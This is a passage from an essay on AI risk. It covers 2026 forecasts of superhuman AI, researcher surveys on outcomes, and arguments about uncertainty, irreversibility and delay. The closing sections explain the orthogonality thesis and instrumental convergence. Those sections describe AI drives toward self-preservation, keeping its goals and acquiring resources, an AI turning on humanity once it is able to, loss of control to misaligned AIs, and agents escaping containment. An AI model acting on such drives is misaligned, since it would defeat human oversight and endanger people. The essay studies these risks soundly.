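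This is a problem for anyone who argues that AI is harmless because it is distant. The sceptics most expected slow change, but they still gave AI almost a one-in-three chance of eventually doing severe harm. One wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". Eleven people are too few to represent all sceptics, and nobody has a record of accurate thousand-year forecasts. Many of the participants said they had no confident predictions about distant events. But the sceptics' answers show that people can think powerful AI is far off and still not expect its effects to be neutral.

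### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 range from next year to the second half of the century. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects some of the earliest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which is what "superhuman AI" usually means. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

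The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind that same month. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Paul Christiano is more alarmed than Patel or Sentinel, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

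Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. He explains why in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters who answered in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

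| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
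| Erdil | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Institute's experts | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

The panel's milestone was lower than most of the others. It counted AI as AGI if it outperformed nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work, at no more than five times the cost of hiring people, and if most of the panel agreed that it existed. Yet the panel's dates were the latest. (They are close to the 2047 median for HLMI that AI Impacts found when it surveyed AI researchers in 2023.)

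The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they thought 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it passes 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, or about 20% overall. These figures are rough because the medians come from different people's answers, but they show that a late median date leaves room for a much earlier arrival.

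The panel answered before most of the year's surprises, and one of its short-term forecasts had nearly been reached before the survey closed. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks a model can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's result was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

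### What moved the dates forward

Patel says AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the autumn of 2026 it had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that mathematicians chose in 2000 as among the hardest and most important in the field.

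The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, replies that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Mathematicians want understanding, and settling conjectures is only part of that. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model. They can find out by testing recipes, and current systems are best at persistent trial and error. He's probably right about what the companies want. But checking a proof can take seconds, while testing a new way to train a large model may take weeks on very expensive computers.

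The AI Futures Project gave more weight to evidence from inside one company. A small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gave the team access to internal test results, staffing figures and about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

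Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Under their model, then less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By November all the authors thought 2027 was likely.

Forecasts that start from the same present speed of AI research can differ enormously depending on whether the acceleration compounds. As a simplified example, suppose AI has doubled the pace of research, so that a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each further year's worth of progress doubles the pace again, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and the whole infinite series adds up to only twelve months. If the pace stays at double, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. In *AI is dramatically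 accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) therefore makes her conclusion conditional, saying that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Erdil doubts that this feedback will compound for long. Computing power and real-world data can't grow as fast as software improves, so for a year or more most of the extra progress would have to come from AI using the same resources more and more efficiently. The feedback would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before stopping. In the conversation Patel published, Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

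METR's figures are also compatible with Erdil's view. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. A speed-up of 1.1 would hardly change anyone's forecast. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Outsiders therefore have to take a good deal on trust.

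When one stage of work speeds up, its output can also pile up at the next. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an Ars Technica report of a study in which AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code. AI research may have similar bottlenecks, although Lorica notes that METR found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

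Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with the sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how useful they are at work. Someone brilliant who forgot everything overnight would be hard to employ. This is close to Ng's point about context. Patel and Kokotajlo still expect automated research to remove such limits, so their early dates depend heavily on AI becoming good at research before it can learn on the job.

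People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. This is evidence against the superforecasters' late dates, but it doesn't show that the fastest forecasts are right, since forecasters can underestimate progress for 2026 and still overestimate it for 2028.

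The AI Futures Project's own dates have also moved. In spring 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August the group's forecasts got only slightly shorter, and its members felt somewhat more confident in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A larger change followed in November. Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but a date that moves by a year or more in one autumn could move again, in either direction.

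In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence a negligible chance that year. This seems right on the present evidence. Superhuman AI could still be decades away, but confidence that it is would be hard to defend.

### Time to prepare

Whether superhuman AI would do harm is a separate question from when it will arrive. Kokotajlo made this point when Patel described him as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. He replied that he didn't think it likely that everyone would be dead in a couple of years, but he thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs in that time unless someone slowed the companies down substantially. His forecast of the date is about research, while his forecast of harm also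 depends on a belief about the AIs' goals.

A later harm would be no smaller, but distance can give people time to prevent it.

In his reply to Ng, Russell argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, he said, people would start a worldwide emergency project at once, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

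Russell's asteroid example answers the claim that a danger decades away can be left alone for now, but it can't establish that AI is dangerous. Astronomers know that a big asteroid will do damage, while whether superhuman AI would do damage is disputed. Astronomers can also calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody has calculated when superhuman AI will arrive. If the arrival date is uncertain, waiting is riskier than with an asteroid, because AI may arrive earlier than expected.

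Russell also thought Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars was the wrong one. That worry sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are spending enormous sums on building more capable AI. He suggested comparing AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

There is still a respectable case for waiting. Ng complained in 2015 that he didn't know how to work on the problem, and work done before anyone has designed the machine may not apply to the one that gets built. Later generations will know more and have better tools. Acting early can also waste public support. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and the subtitle of his conversation with Kokotajlo gives one reason, that "people still won't understand what's at stake". A pause that few people understood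 might not last long.

This argument was strong in 1951, when Turing could have done little about superhuman AI besides warn people. It is weaker now that researchers have capable systems to experiment on. It also assumes that there will be a warning, that people will recognise it, and that enough time will remain afterwards.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, he and many other computer scientists said a superintelligence wouldn't emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They said the time to panic would be when certain signs appeared, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and then AIs solving the Millennium Prize problems. Aaronson thinks the signs have now appeared, and he is exasperated by people who respond by naming a new one. Some of them may have good reasons, since a sign that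 once seemed to require general intelligence can turn out not to. But people who name a new sign every time would not accept any sign as a reason to panic.

Formal alarms have a similar problem. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds, one of which is progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. In the filing for its share offering, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, read the policy alongside the report and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Waiting for an alarm is a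 poor plan if experts with inside access can't tell whether it has gone off.

Governments may not act quickly after a warning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030.

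The same experts attributed about 67% of the total risk of a global catastrophe to AI if AI progressed rapidly, and about 30% if it progressed slowly. These percentages are AI's share of that risk and don't measure its size.

More time before superhuman AI arrives helps only if people use it, and some evidence suggests that using it lowers the risk. In the 2023 study, six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

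### A late median and an early risk

It is a mistake to plan only for the single date that people who expect a long wait usually give. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which would leave 14 years to prepare, but he also gives about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029.

The two figures are consistent because he is unsure which of two scenarios will happen. In one, AI speeds up AI research, and the major advances all come within a few years. In the other, that feedback dies out and progress continues at roughly its old pace for a decade or more. He thinks the slow scenario is more likely, so his median falls there. The median is almost no guide to what happens in the fast scenario.

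Suppose that making superhuman AI safe would take five years of serious work. If people began at the end of 2026, they would finish at the end of 2031, and on Erdil's figures there would be at least a one-in-five chance that the AI came first. If they waited until 2035 so that they finished on his median date, that chance would be about one in two, because the median is the date by which the AI is as likely as not to have arrived. This treats full automation and AI better than any expert as roughly the same event, which isn't quite right but doesn't affect the point.

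Suppose, for illustration, that superhuman AI arriving before the work is done has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. Then the risk from an arrival before 2029 alone is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. If the chance of an early arrival is 10%, the low end of Erdil's range, the risk is 1%. A sceptic in the 2023 study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The forecast still affects this calculation. Someone who gave an early arrival one chance in a thousand would get a risk of 0.01%, and could reasonably leave the problem for later. But a median forecast of 2040 or 2050 doesn't come close to implying odds that low.

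Uncertainty about when superhuman AI will arrive is a reason to prepare for a late date as well as an early one. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it depends on AI arriving after 2027, or if it assumes arrival in 2027 and has no fallback. A company that spent its whole safety budget on an emergency next year, for example, might have nothing left for a more capable system in 2035. Kokotajlo's odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 are at least two and a half times Erdil's, but according to Patel, both agree that either figure is high enough to require a sensible plan.

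## Whether unknown effects count as neutral

The one-in-ten chance of catastrophe in that last calculation was invented. Someone who thinks nobody can know what superhuman AI would do may refuse to name any number, and may treat the effect as neutral until people learn more. This has practical consequences, because a person who expects a neutral effect has no reason to pay for safety research or to speed up the AI's development for its benefits.

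### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. It told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point, and asked how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run, with each respondent dividing 100% among five outcomes. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for the 2,704 who answered the question.

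| Outcome | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than they do now | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

At least half of the respondents gave a neutral outcome a chance of 20% or less, leaving 80% or more for good or bad outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' October 2025 article on the survey, reports the same 20% median in industry and in academia, and among people who had thought about the subject a lot or a little.

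The medians add up to only 75%, even though each person's answers had to total 100%, because the median for each outcome can come from a different person. Suppose one person is certain of a good outcome, another of a neutral one and a third of a bad one. For each outcome the three answers are 0%, 0% and 100%, so every median is zero. Means still total 100%. On average, respondents gave 32% to the two extremes together, one and a half times what they gave to a neutral outcome.

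Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, which is very different from expecting a neutral one. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. AI Impacts says that high hopes and dire concerns "are usually found together". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks such wide uncertainty is wise and that expecting a neutral outcome "makes little sense". That goes too far, since the surveyed researchers gave neutrality about a one in five chance, though it was far from their main expectation.

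Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher believes. That assumption seems fair here, because the question is what such AI would do if it were built.

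Dietterich has a better case about wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, although Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the replies were unrepresentative and found none large enough to change the results much. The survey is good evidence of what researchers believe but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is, because nobody has a record of predicting such things well.

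### Fifty years of asking

Researchers have long been divided about this. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions a poll from about 1972 of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

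Müller and Bostrom's survey, in 2012 and 2013, offered the five outcomes that AI Impacts later used. They approached 549 people and 170 replied. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding, requiring only a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. On average, respondents gave a 17% probability to a neutral outcome and 31% to a bad or extremely bad one, including 18% to an extremely bad one.

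The mean for "extremely bad" was twice as high as in 2023, but that doesn't show that researchers have become more worried. Two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI, and the means for these two groups were 24% and 18%. The mean was 8% among the most-cited AI researchers and 6% among members of a Greek AI association, both close to the 9% of 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and its successor show a real fall in the mean between 2022 and 2023, from 14% to 9%, though the median stayed at 5%.

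In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. These last two surveys asked questions too different to measure a change in opinion, but neither result suggests that researchers think the pace of AI development makes no difference.

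### When the average comes out at zero

Someone who accepts that the outcome might be very good or very bad can still claim that the possibilities balance, so the expected value is zero. This is true only if the outcomes have particular probabilities and values.

Take an invented researcher who gives the five outcomes 10%, 30%, 40%, 15% and 5%, in the order of the table. This person thinks a neutral outcome is the likeliest of the five. Let an extremely good outcome be worth +100, a good one +10, a neutral one 0 and a bad one −10. People disagree most about how bad a disaster would be, so leave that as −X. The expected value is:

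0.10 × 100 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.40 × 0 − 0.15 × 10 − 0.05 × X = 11.5 − 0.05X

This is zero only if X is exactly 230.

| Value of an extremely bad outcome | Expected value of the AI |
|---|---|
| −100 | +6.5 |
| −230 | 0 |
| −1,000 | −38.5 |
| −10,000 | −488.5 |

Two people can agree about every probability and still reach opposite conclusions about the AI because they disagree about how much extinction would lose. Someone who thinks extinction would be exactly as bad as great flourishing would be good gets +6.5 and should be mildly in favour of the AI. Someone who thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as that should be strongly against the AI.

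Small changes in the probabilities matter too. If X is 230 and the researcher moves one percentage point from "neutral" to "extremely bad", the expected value falls from zero to −2.3. If the mean answers from 2023 replace the invented ones, the expected value is zero when X is about 268. With the means from 2012–13, it is zero when X is about 142. Calling the expected effect neutral is therefore a precise claim about probabilities and values.

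An average of zero would also leave out the one-in-twenty chance of disaster. Because of that chance, the researcher has a reason to pay for work that might prevent disaster, unlike a colleague who is certain of a neutral outcome.

### Giving every possibility the same chance

People who think any probability here is a guess sometimes resort to the *principle of indifference*. Under this principle, you should give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to think one more likely than another. It works well for a die, because the six faces are alike in every way that affects how it lands.

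Treating every possibility as equally likely gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. If the choices are "extinction" and "survival", each gets 50%. If they are the survey's five outcomes, the extremely bad one gets 20%. If you then split "extremely good" into ten kinds of utopia, the extremely bad outcome falls to about 7%, although you have learned nothing about AI.

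The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an example in which no way of dividing up the possibilities is obviously right. A factory makes cubes with sides up to a metre long. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has sides of half a metre or less is one in two. But such a cube has a volume of at most one eighth of a cubic metre, so if every volume is equally likely, the chance is one in eight. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory can't say whether to treat lengths or volumes as equally likely.

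Even if people agree on how to divide up the outcomes, equal probabilities aren't enough to make the expected effect neutral. If each of the survey's five outcomes has a 20% chance, then on the values above the expected value is 20 − 0.2X. This is zero if X is 100, because the good and bad outcomes then cancel out, but −26 if X is 230. Someone who infers neutrality from ignorance has to assume that the values are symmetric as well as the probabilities, and has no evidence for either assumption.

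### When unknown effects cancel

Some unknown effects cancel out, and people couldn't make everyday decisions if they weren't able to ignore them. For example, if you help a stranger across the road, you might delay a driver by a few seconds, so that the driver gets home later and conceives a different child that night. That child might grow up to be a tyrant, but the child who would otherwise have been born would have been just as likely to become one, so the possibility gives you no reason not to help.

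In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Some two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that nearly all the consequences of an ordinary act are similarly unforeseeable, so anyone who judges acts by their total consequences has almost no basis for judging them. He doubts that these unforeseeable consequences can be assumed to cancel out, partly because of the problems with the principle of indifference.

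Hilary Greaves defended a limited version of the cancelling argument in *Cluelessness* (2016). She thinks it works for the stranger at the kerb, because each story about harm from helping is matched by an equally good story about harm from not helping. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are definite reasons to expect a large effect in one direction, different reasons to expect one in the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that saves children from malaria. Saving them affects the size of later generations, and there are serious arguments that this would be good and that it would be bad. Those arguments don't match each other, so there is no reason to think they cancel.

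One way to test whether unknown effects cancel out is to swap the options and see whether the claim is still as plausible. "Helping the stranger could lead to a tyrant" and "not helping the stranger could lead to a tyrant" are equally plausible. But "building superhuman AI could lead to extinction because the AI has a misaligned goal" becomes "not building superhuman AI could lead to extinction because the AI has a misaligned goal", which makes no sense. Not building it could be disastrous in other ways, for example if people failed to stop a pandemic that it would have stopped. But the evidence about pandemics is unrelated to the evidence about AI's goals, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two risks were the same size.

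The effects of superhuman AI are therefore a case of complex cluelessness at best. Some philosophers think that a person in this position should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the invented researcher can say only that the chance of an extremely bad outcome is between 1% and 20%, with any increase coming out of the chance of the neutral outcome. If X is 230, the expected value is between +9.2 and −34.5. Some philosophers say that either choice is then permissible, and others would decide mainly by the bad end of the range.

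A range of possible effects isn't the same as zero effect, and a simple test separates the two. If superhuman AI had no effect on how well off people are, then superhuman AI plus ten pounds for everyone would be clearly worth having. But hardly anyone who is unsure about superhuman AI would be won over by the ten pounds, because they don't know how to compare its effect with zero, and a small bonus doesn't help.

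### What can't be undone

Uncertainty about an effect matters less if people can reverse it. A town that isn't sure whether a one-way system will help can try it for six months and take the signs down. It can't do that with a dam that floods a valley full of rare plants.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop wild land when development is permanent and people expect to learn more about its costs. They showed that developing now has a drawback that is easy to overlook, because it gives up the chance to use what people learn later. This holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result.

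The same reasoning applies to the invented researcher. If X is 230, building the AI immediately has an expected value of zero. Suppose a few years of research could produce a test that always detected an extremely bad AI before anyone switched it on and never raised a false alarm. People would then build the AI only in the other 95% of cases, and the expected value would rise to 11.5. A test that caught only half of the disasters would raise it to 5.75. So research could be very valuable to someone who thinks that building the AI is neutral on average.

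If people could always switch the AI off and repair the damage, they could learn most of what they need to know about its effects by building it and watching what happened. Extinction would make this impossible, and loss of control might too. Some people who work on AI think loss of control could come soon. Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

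Others doubt that much about AI will be irreversible. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) points out that very few human decisions have stayed fixed for even hundreds of years, the main exceptions being choices about the major religions. He thought it unlikely that anyone would make a truly irreversible decision about AI soon, even if progress was rapid. The history of human institutions supports him. Laws and empires end partly because the people who maintain them die and their successors want something else. An AI that could copy itself and keep the same goals would not have that weakness, so history may be a poor guide to AI.

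Delay helps only if people use the time, and a less careful government or company might take the gamble in the meantime.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A well-known weakness of this reasoning is that if X can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny probability of disaster will dominate the calculation. For example, if the loss from extinction is set at a trillion to account for everyone who might live in the distant future, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction counts as −1,000, which outweighs every ordinary benefit AI could bring.

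Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow with more happiness than the world has ever contained. You don't believe him, but he can raise his offer until the prize, multiplied by the tiny probability you give his promise, is worth more than what is in the wallet. Most people conclude that the calculation is flawed, though nobody has found a fix that everyone accepts. The same calculation can also be used to support any cause. Someone could claim that there is a one-in-a-billion chance that *not* building superhuman AI will doom humanity, which would imply that everyone should build it at once.

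So a vast loss alone is a bad argument for caution, but researchers put the chance of disaster from AI far above one in a billion. The median in the AI Impacts survey was 5%, and the lower of the Forecasting Research Institute's figures was 2%. People buy insurance against much less likely events, and no airline would fly a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. The invented researcher didn't need astronomical numbers either, because the expected value turned negative once a disaster was a little more than twice as bad as great flourishing was good.

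The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of many claims about existential risk, questions whether the loss is so vast. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) considers a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity survives four more centuries on average. Halving the risk for this century only raises that to 4.5. If the risk is 2% a century, the average is 49 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises it to 49.5. The gain in both cases is worth half a century of human life.

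On Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is, and never more than one century of human life. This is surprising, because people who think the risk is high usually think that reducing it is more valuable. To conclude that reducing it has astronomical value, you must also believe that the risk will soon fall and stay very low for a long time. Some people believe this, and a few think a friendly superintelligence would bring it about, but it needs its own argument. Even so, half a century's worth of human life is enormous by ordinary standards, comparable to a large part of the remaining lives of everyone alive today.

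### Arguments with many steps

A long argument can look more convincing than it is, because doubts about each step compound even when no single step looks weak. Richard Ngo's second species argument has four claims, and someone might think each is 80% likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is about 6%.

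Garfinkel made a broader complaint about the published case for extinction by accident. In 2018 that case consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and much of it was written before the rise of deep learning. It relied on abstract notions such as "optimization power" and on toy examples, like an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips. Garfinkel found it hard to relate these to actual machine learning, where engineers shape a system's behaviour while it becomes capable instead of giving a goal to a system that is already highly intelligent. He concluded that the arguments were not decisive. His complaint about toy examples was fair at the time, but it has less force now because there has been far more experimental work since then.

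He also distinguished the size of an effect from anyone's ability to influence it. An Englishman in 1780 could have been right that industry would transform the world and still have had no idea how to make it turn out better for people today. If superhuman AI is like that, its effects could be very large, but there might still be little point in worrying about them.

Garfinkel still thought that work on AI safety and governance compared well with most other ways to improve the future, because it had at least a plausible route to doing good and fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing it with the very long term in mind. Doubt about a long argument should move a person back towards what they would have believed without it, which isn't necessarily that nothing will happen. Agar's case for expecting people to control superintelligence also has several steps, since people must notice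 faults early, correct them, and find that the corrections still work in much more capable systems. Anyone who discounts one side's argument because it is long should discount the other's for the same reason.

### What waiting costs

The calculation so far has left out the harm from delay. If superhuman AI could cure most diseases, each year without it would mean millions of preventable deaths, which are as irreversible as any others.

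Bostrom, whose 2014 book did so much to spread alarm about superintelligence, has recently put this case himself. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, rather than to Russian roulette. Everyone alive is going to die of something. Suppose that a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and could expect 400 with it, if it doesn't kill them. Judged only by expected years of life, the gamble pays as long as the chance of death is below 90%, because a 10% chance of 400 years is worth 40. (These figures are for illustration, and many people would reject a bet like that even at much better odds.)

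Even people with a high tolerance for risk may have reason to delay. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would deprive 0.7% of humanity of the long lives they could have had. For the people alive today, the delay is still worth it if it lowers the chance that the AI kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Early research might easily reduce the risk that much, but a tenth year of research might not. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed models. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to move quickly until the AI is nearly ready and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

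He deliberately counts only people who already exist. If people not yet born also count, extinction means losing far more than the lives of those it kills, while a year's delay does very little harm to future generations, so a much smaller cut in the risk would justify the wait. In Thorstad's model, the extra loss would be a few centuries of human life if later risks stayed high, and much more if they fell.

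## Whether capable AI would have goals that conflict with ours

How long it is worth waiting for superhuman AI depends on how likely it is to turn out badly, which depends largely on what goals it would have. Nobody can inspect the goals of a machine that doesn't exist yet, so some researchers have worked out what would follow from having almost any goal, while others have tested how current models behave when their instructions conflict with their makers' wishes.

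### Why cleverness doesn't settle the goal

Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis starts from his definition of intelligence as skill at finding means to an end. Searching for the best plan is the same kind of work whatever the plan is for. A navigation app, for example, is as good at finding routes to a casino as to a hospital.

Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. An AI could likewise fail a philosopher's test of rationality and still be far better than people at achieving its goals.

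Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal. In 2012 he guessed that an AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That was plausible when people expected programmers to write goals by hand, but it is less obvious now because language models learn a great deal about human values from text before anyone tries to give them a goal.

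Bostrom thinks people could predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even without knowing its goal, by asking what would help it achieve almost any goal.

### Means that serve almost any end

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". An AI with a harmless goal could therefore still do harm. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares these drives to the need for fuel, since almost all drivers have to fill up on the way, wherever they are going.

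Bostrom lists five such means, and gives reasons why an agent might not want each of them.

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An AI that is still running can keep working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal could do the work |
| Keeping its present goal | A later self with another goal would stop working towards this one | Changing the goal could make its promises believable |
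| Becoming more intelligent | It would make better decisions | It can get good advice, or the improvement costs too much |
| Improving its technology | It would get more out of the same materials | It would never use the invention enough to repay the work |
| Getting more resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose | Rivals have already taken them |

Even a modest goal might not limit the resources an AI tries to acquire. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps checking that it has counted correctly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the AI has no other aims, even a tiny gain is enough to justify more equipment for checking. If it had even a slight preference for saving electricity, it would stop after a few counts.

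Bostrom also warns that an AI's good behaviour could depend on its circumstances. An AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most digits. If it became able to produce more by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had not changed.

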